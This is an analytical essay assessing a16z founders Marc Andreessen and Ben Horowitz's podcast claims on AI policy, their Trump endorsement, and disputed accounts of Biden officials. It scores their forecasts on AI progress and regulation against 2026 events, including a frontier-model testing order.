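Masnick (2026) uses the podcast as evidence to argue that the founders backed Trump to gain access to power, and that their complaints about AI policy were never the real reason.

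Masnick's evidence includes the July 2024 episode, in which the founders complained that Biden would not see them and talked warmly about Trump's family. Horowitz mentioned that Ivanka Trump and her children had just been at his house. Masnick also cites an interview in which Tim Miller of The Bulwark asked Jason Calacanis, an investor and another of All-In's hosts, why technology investors resented Biden, who had not raised their taxes. "Because Biden didn't return their calls," Calacanis said. Calacanis does not speak for a16z, and he said he was explaining how Silicon Valley thinks, not giving his own view.

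The founders' earlier statements count against the strong version of this charge. Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay warning against AI regulation, in June 2023, as TechCrunch noted. That was four months before Biden's executive order and a year before the dinner with Trump at Bedminster, so his position did not depend on a president's attention. He also named a tax proposal as his final straw, and he could have opposed a tax on his own fortune without feeling snubbed.

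Commercial interest explains more of the record than access does. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported that the founders warned the future of their business was "literally at stake". That fear would also explain why they wanted the meetings.

Masnick has a stronger case about what happened next. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted the release of frontier models, and he could find no public sign that the founders regretted their choice. Government approval before release is close to the licensing that McCune had attacked on The a16z Show, and someone who opposed it on principle would presumably object whoever was president. Horowitz did defend open models on the show a month after Masnick's article, but that is not the same as opposing the president's measures.

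There are other explanations for the silence. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* treats it all as a miscalculation by Trump's technology backers, who wanted faster AI development and got a president who slowed it. ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down.) The founders could also dislike the restrictions but keep quiet because they wanted the same White House to help override state laws. In that case, access would not be why they chose Trump, but it would now affect which disagreements with him they air.

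### What Biden's officials said about AI

The dispute over accuracy is about a story that Andreessen told most fully on another podcast, The Joe Rogan Experience. Episode *#2234* (2024), released on 26 November, billed him as cohost of The Ben & Marc Show. He told Rogan that meetings with the Biden administration that spring were the most alarming he had ever attended. As transcribed in Legal Insurrection's *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan ‘to Control AI’* (2024), he said officials told him that AI would come down to two or three companies under complete government control, and that he shouldn't bother with startups because "there's no way that we're going to permit that to happen". When Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that, Andreessen answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

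In the July episode, as Techdirt transcribed it, Horowitz said the White House expected startups not to matter, a forecast he thought was mistaken. By November the story was about a plan to forbid competition. Andreessen had already raised alarm in July with his claim about classified mathematics, but the accusation depends on the difference between predicting that startups will fail and refusing to let them succeed. An official could have said the first, and an investor already worried about regulation could have heard the second. Horowitz could also have left out the worst part in July.

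Andreessen did not clearly tell Rogan's listeners who had said these things. Even a sympathetic conservative blogger at Power Line wondered which official would have laid out such a plan, and thought it improbable that one had. TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knew how the others present would recall the conversation, and that the administration's public measures were less drastic than what he described. The public record makes his account less likely but does not refute it, because officials may say harsher things in private than they put into an order.

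Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contradicted Andreessen more directly. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, Altman said that he and other companies had met the administration and had never heard of a plan to let only a few companies build AI and then give them orders. But OpenAI would presumably have been one of those companies, which gives Altman a reason to deny the plan existed. He was also describing his own meetings, not Andreessen's. Notes taken at the meetings, or an account from a named official who attended, would be better evidence than either man's recollection.

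A video of Andreessen's remarks resurfaced in March 2026, and Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied "True" and added that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, reported that Sacks's post drew nearly 60 million views in a day. Sacks had not been part of the Biden administration, so his agreement is not independent evidence of what its officials said. But his post spread a disputed recollection much more widely than a16z's own podcasts could have.

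## Which forecasts held up

The table below covers only statements about AI's progress or regulation made on The Ben & Marc Show and The a16z Show, including episodes released when the latter was called The a16z Podcast. The scope is fixed because selective quotation could make the founders look foolish or far-sighted. It excludes essays, posts and interviews on other people's programmes, where Andreessen has said some of his most quotable things. The verdicts reflect events up to early December 2026. "Mixed" means that part of a forecast came true and part did not, and "unresolved" means that events have not yet tested it.

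Some dramatic predictions can't be tested because the events they depended on never happened. Hetzner reported that in July 2024 Horowitz summed up the effect of Biden's proposed tax on unrealised gains as "Presto chango, we're Argentina", but the tax never became law.

| Released | Forecast | It would be wrong if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2024 | AI models will see "really dramatic improvement" (Andreessen) | Later models were only slightly better | Held |
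| 16 July 2024 | Trump will repeal Biden's AI order (both founders) | The order survived | Held |
| 16 July 2024 | Trump will not hamstring AI developers (Andreessen) | His government delayed or restricted leading models | Failed |
| 5 November 2024 | Leading models are "hitting the same ceiling" (Andreessen) | Later models were far more capable | Failed |
| 12 November 2024 | Trump's win will "change everything" for startups (episode title) | Policy on crypto, AI and energy stayed the same | Mixed |
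| 7 January 2026 | The risk of a ruinous federal AI law is "very low" (Andreessen) | Congress passed one | Held |
| 7 January 2026 | Rivals with "far less resources" can catch up with the best models (Andreessen) | The leaders pulled away | Mixed |
| 7 January 2026 | Strict state laws will kill AI development (Andreessen) | AI companies thrived under them | Unresolved |
| 7 January 2026 | Washington will take over AI regulation from the states (Andreessen) | Congress left the states in charge | Unresolved |

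Adding up the results would mislead, because some of these forecasts were much easier than others.

### The first year under Trump

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, as Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* notes. The founders deserve only a little credit for predicting this. Andreessen had read the promise aloud from Trump's platform, and they had just had dinner with Trump, so they were simply trusting him to keep it.

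The episode of 12 November 2024 is harder to score because "change everything" is so vague. *How Trump's Victory Could Reshape the Future for Startups*, a blog post by a startup founder who watched it, gives a better idea of what the two expected. They complained that banks had dropped law-abiding crypto companies, but were optimistic about crypto's future. They also warned that too many rules could stifle AI, and discussed reviving nuclear power to supply the electricity AI needs.

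They were largely right about crypto. A year later Sacks told Horowitz and colleagues that the administration had stopped the prosecutions and account closures the industry had complained about. Congress had also passed the GENIUS Act, which gave stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) a legal framework. Their forecast about nuclear power is unresolved. Trump had signed orders to speed up permits, but Sacks expected new plants to take five or ten years and said data centres would run on gas in the meantime.

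The forecast looked accurate on AI for more than a year. A month after the inauguration, Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), Andreessen said he had been very worried about ruinous federal legislation two years earlier, but now saw little interest in either party in "doing anything that would prevent us from beating China".

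### The turn in 2026

The change began that spring with Mythos, an Anthropic model whose capacity for cyberattacks alarmed officials. The White House prepared an executive order on testing such models. Trump put off signing it in May, then signed a revised version in June. A reader commented under Transformer's article that the two versions were eleven days apart and that the second cut a 90-day period to 30 days.

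Under the order, companies share new frontier models with the government for testing. If a model passes a classified threshold for cyber capability, the government gets exclusive access to it for up to 30 days, apparently so that officials can protect power grids and other critical systems before attackers have similar tools. The scheme is voluntary, and the same reader points to a clause that rules out any requirement before release, but Transformer expected companies to face immense pressure to take part.

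The administration then restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, which led Masnick to ask whether the founders regretted their choice of candidate. These restrictions are the closest thing to compulsion in the sequence, because they limited what particular companies could release.

The next steps were also voluntary. On 29 September companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

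Congress passed none of this, so Andreessen's January forecast about legislation held, but the broader expectation from July 2024 did not. According to Hetzner, Andreessen had then presented Trump as someone who understood that America could not hamstring its own technology companies while racing China. Listeners would have had little reason to expect Trump's government to hold back frontier models, as it later did.

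Trump's order goes further than the Biden order he revoked in one respect, because companies that take part may have to wait 30 days before releasing a model. Participation is voluntary. Biden's order required developers to report their safety tests but did not delay releases. Sacks had told Horowitz and colleagues that a system of government approval "would be a disaster" for Silicon Valley. He also said that new models arrive every three or four months, and a 30-day wait would take up a quarter to a third of that time.

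None of the six companies in the December agreement is a small startup, so Perault's complaint about Biden's voluntary commitments also applies to Trump's.

### The ceiling that gave way

Andreessen has taken both sides on how far AI models would improve. He and Horowitz discussed the question at length in a16z's *The State of AI with Marc & Ben* (2024), which they recorded in April and released in June. The Podchaser transcript has no speaker labels, but Andreessen addresses Horowitz by name often enough that readers can tell them apart.

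They asked whether the largest models would become a hundred times better. Horowitz expected them to know more and make fewer mistakes, but he suspected they might get only as good as the smartest humans, because they learn from human descriptions of the world. He also wondered whether a model could work out something entirely new, such as a law of physics.

Andreessen then argued the optimistic case. He said developers could train a model for longer on the same data, or on data that other models had generated. More chips would become available, and good engineers were cleaning up systems that scientists had built. He described a loop in which a model solves a problem step by step and its developers retrain it on the answers, so that each round improves its reasoning. He saw eight or ten such routes and found it hard to imagine that none would lead to dramatic improvement. Horowitz agreed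 that it was "for sure going to happen".

Both this forecast and the reasons for it were good. Labs later built their reasoning models by training them on step-by-step solutions to problems, roughly as Andreessen had described.

In spring 2024 Andreessen passed on the view of a researcher who thought more data might not even be necessary. By election day he sounded different. Observer (2024) quoted him from a podcast released on 5 November, which may be *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), as the dates match. He said that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been far ahead two years earlier, but that six models were now "on par with that" and "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Benzinga's *AI Capabilities Plateauing, Say Andreessen Horowitz Founders* reported that the founders blamed shortages of data and limits on computing power.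 Ten days after the podcast, *‘We’re running out of human knowledge’ to train AI* (Berger, 2024) reported that Andreessen thought the data shortage would set off a hiring boom.

The remark combines two claims. The first, that the leading labs had drawn level with each other, was reasonable and stayed roughly true for some time. A year later Sacks told the hosts that five companies kept overtaking one another and that none had pulled away. The second, that progress was running into a limit, was badly wrong.

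The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). The result also partly answers Horowitz's question about new discoveries, since a model that had only learned to repeat what humans already knew could not have settled a problem that no human had solved.

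In their November 2025 conversation, the hosts asked Sacks about a forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that automated AI researchers would exist by 2028. Sacks was sceptical. He said a researcher has to set objectives and change course when something fails, and he saw no evidence that AI was learning to set objectives. One of the hosts said he broadly agreed. Altman's date is still more than a year away, so the disagreement is unresolved.

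By January 2026, Andreessen no longer held that large models were hitting a ceiling on their capabilities. He said on The a16z Show that people at the big labs were telling him they had "like 800 new ideas", and that he expected large models to keep improving very quickly. In April the firm posted an interview with him, first aired on another podcast, under the title *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026).

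### Did the opponents misjudge AI?

Transformer argues that the failed forecasts all failed for the same reason, that the loudest opponents of regulation believed models would never become powerful enough to threaten national security. Their case collapsed, it says, once Mythos became that powerful. In its view, some kind of regulation was inevitable for anyone who had expected rapid progress.

On the podcast, Andreessen spoke of a ceiling for AI eighteen months before a model settled a mathematical problem that had been open since 1946. Sacks predicted on the show that "AI doomerism" would discredit itself within a few years, as he thought predictions of climate catastrophe had done. His misjudgement mattered more than a podcaster's because he was the White House's AI adviser at the time.

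The January 2026 episode fits less well. In it, Andreessen correctly predicted that models would improve rapidly. He also said that Washington had lost interest in restrictive laws, but he was wrong to think that rivalry with China would keep politicians from getting involved. Officials who fear China have an obvious reason to want to examine a model that could attack American infrastructure, and to do so before anyone in Beijing does.

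The founders also have a defence that does not depend on predicting AI's progress. Horowitz said in July 2024 that rules should wait until something happens that needs them. On that view, the June order could be an example of the approach working as intended. The government responded to a dangerous capability with a narrow, voluntary scheme aimed at it, after years in which it had not made developers seek permission for harmless models.

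Whether the defence succeeds depends on what counts as a problem. Horowitz compared AI with cars, where legislators could learn from accidents. In 2026 the government acted on what a model could do, before any accident on the scale it feared. If a capability is enough to justify a rule, somebody has to measure capabilities before release, and Biden's order had required developers to report such tests. Trump's revocation ended that requirement, and sixteen months later officials were arranging access to new models during what Transformer calls a chaotic few weeks. It is hard to know whether officials would have been aware of the danger sooner if they had still been receiving the reports.

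Waiting also worked this time partly because officials with early access to a model can reduce the danger by finding and repairing weak software. A month of early access would do less against a model that helped someone design a pathogen, and the order does not cover biological risks at all. Andreessen's language elsewhere also makes it harder to believe that he is waiting for evidence. Transformer quotes him calling such regulation "a form of murder".

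### Startups and open models

Horowitz gave startups sensible advice in the 2024 episode. He said a company that makes a "full frontal assault" on the biggest labs probably has a real problem, because the labs have so much money. He thought spending two years catching up with GPT-4 would be a bad mistake. But he saw room for models that do something different, such as ElevenLabs' voice model or the one Databricks built to work with a business's own data. Andreessen expected models of every size. He compared AI with computing, which began with a few giant mainframes and ended with chips in thermostats.

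By January 2026 Andreessen was more confident that others could catch up with the leading AI labs. He told The a16z Show that once one lab had shown something was possible, others could copy it with far less money, and that a small model typically matched the leaders after six to twelve months. He cited Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, which had roughly equalled the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 on benchmarks.

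Andreessen has been about right on open models so far. In December 2026 the best of them were some months behind the strongest public models, though the leading labs also had stronger unreleased models. The American startups that a16z hoped to see at the frontier have done less well. The strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models were Chinese. Andreessen had already called Anthropic and OpenAI "new incumbents". The firm has backed new model companies led by Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, both formerly of OpenAI, and by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Andreessen described such efforts as early but promising, and it is too soon to say they have failed.

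His estimate of the delay also has implications for safety, and they do not help the firm's case. If open models trail by six to twelve months, anyone will be able to download a model with Mythos's abilities within about a year of Mythos appearing. A 30-day head start for the government would cover only a small part of that gap. The faster open models catch up, the less time there is to wait for a problem before writing a rule.

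### State laws

Andreessen's strongest forecasts about the states concern California's SB 1047, which he said would have "completely killed AI development" there. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can test the claim, but it looks exaggerated. Andreessen pictured academics and hobbyists facing lawsuits years after publishing a model, whereas the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It could still have hurt smaller developers indirectly if large companies had stopped releasing the open models those developers build on.

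He used Europe as a warning, saying the EU's AI Act had largely killed AI development there. He made an exception for Mistral, an a16z investment that he said was doing very well.

There is little sign yet that state rules are causing American startups to collapse. According to Sacks, the states had already passed more than 100 AI measures by November 2025. Two months later, Andreessen told listeners that AI companies were increasing their revenue at an "absolutely unprecedented takeoff rate". State rules could still do real harm later, since many of the measures don't concern model developers and New York's RAISE Act was only weeks old when he spoke. A better test would be to count the companies that leave a state, withdraw a product or close because of compliance costs.

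Colorado is the closest example. Andreessen said the state had passed a "very draconian" law over the objections of startups around Denver and Boulder, and was trying to back out a year later. This supports his view that states can write bad laws, but it also suggests that a state can begin to correct a mistake without Congress.

Andreessen expected Congress to put the federal government in charge of AI regulation, but gave no date. He conceded that the moratorium on state AI laws that failed in summer 2025 had been "too much of a stretch", partly because it would have blocked some laws he thought states should be free to pass. The White House was still pressing Congress for preemption in June 2026, and Democrats won control in November.

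Preemption may come in a form the firm dislikes. Sacks warned in the same November 2025 conversation that many supporters of a national standard really wanted to "federalize the most onerous version" of the state laws. Transformer reports that Senator Cruz, who was dismissive of AI risks for years, has since begun urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk". A law that overrode the states and also required testing of frontier models would make Andreessen's forecast about preemption correct, but could make his forecast about federal legislation wrong.
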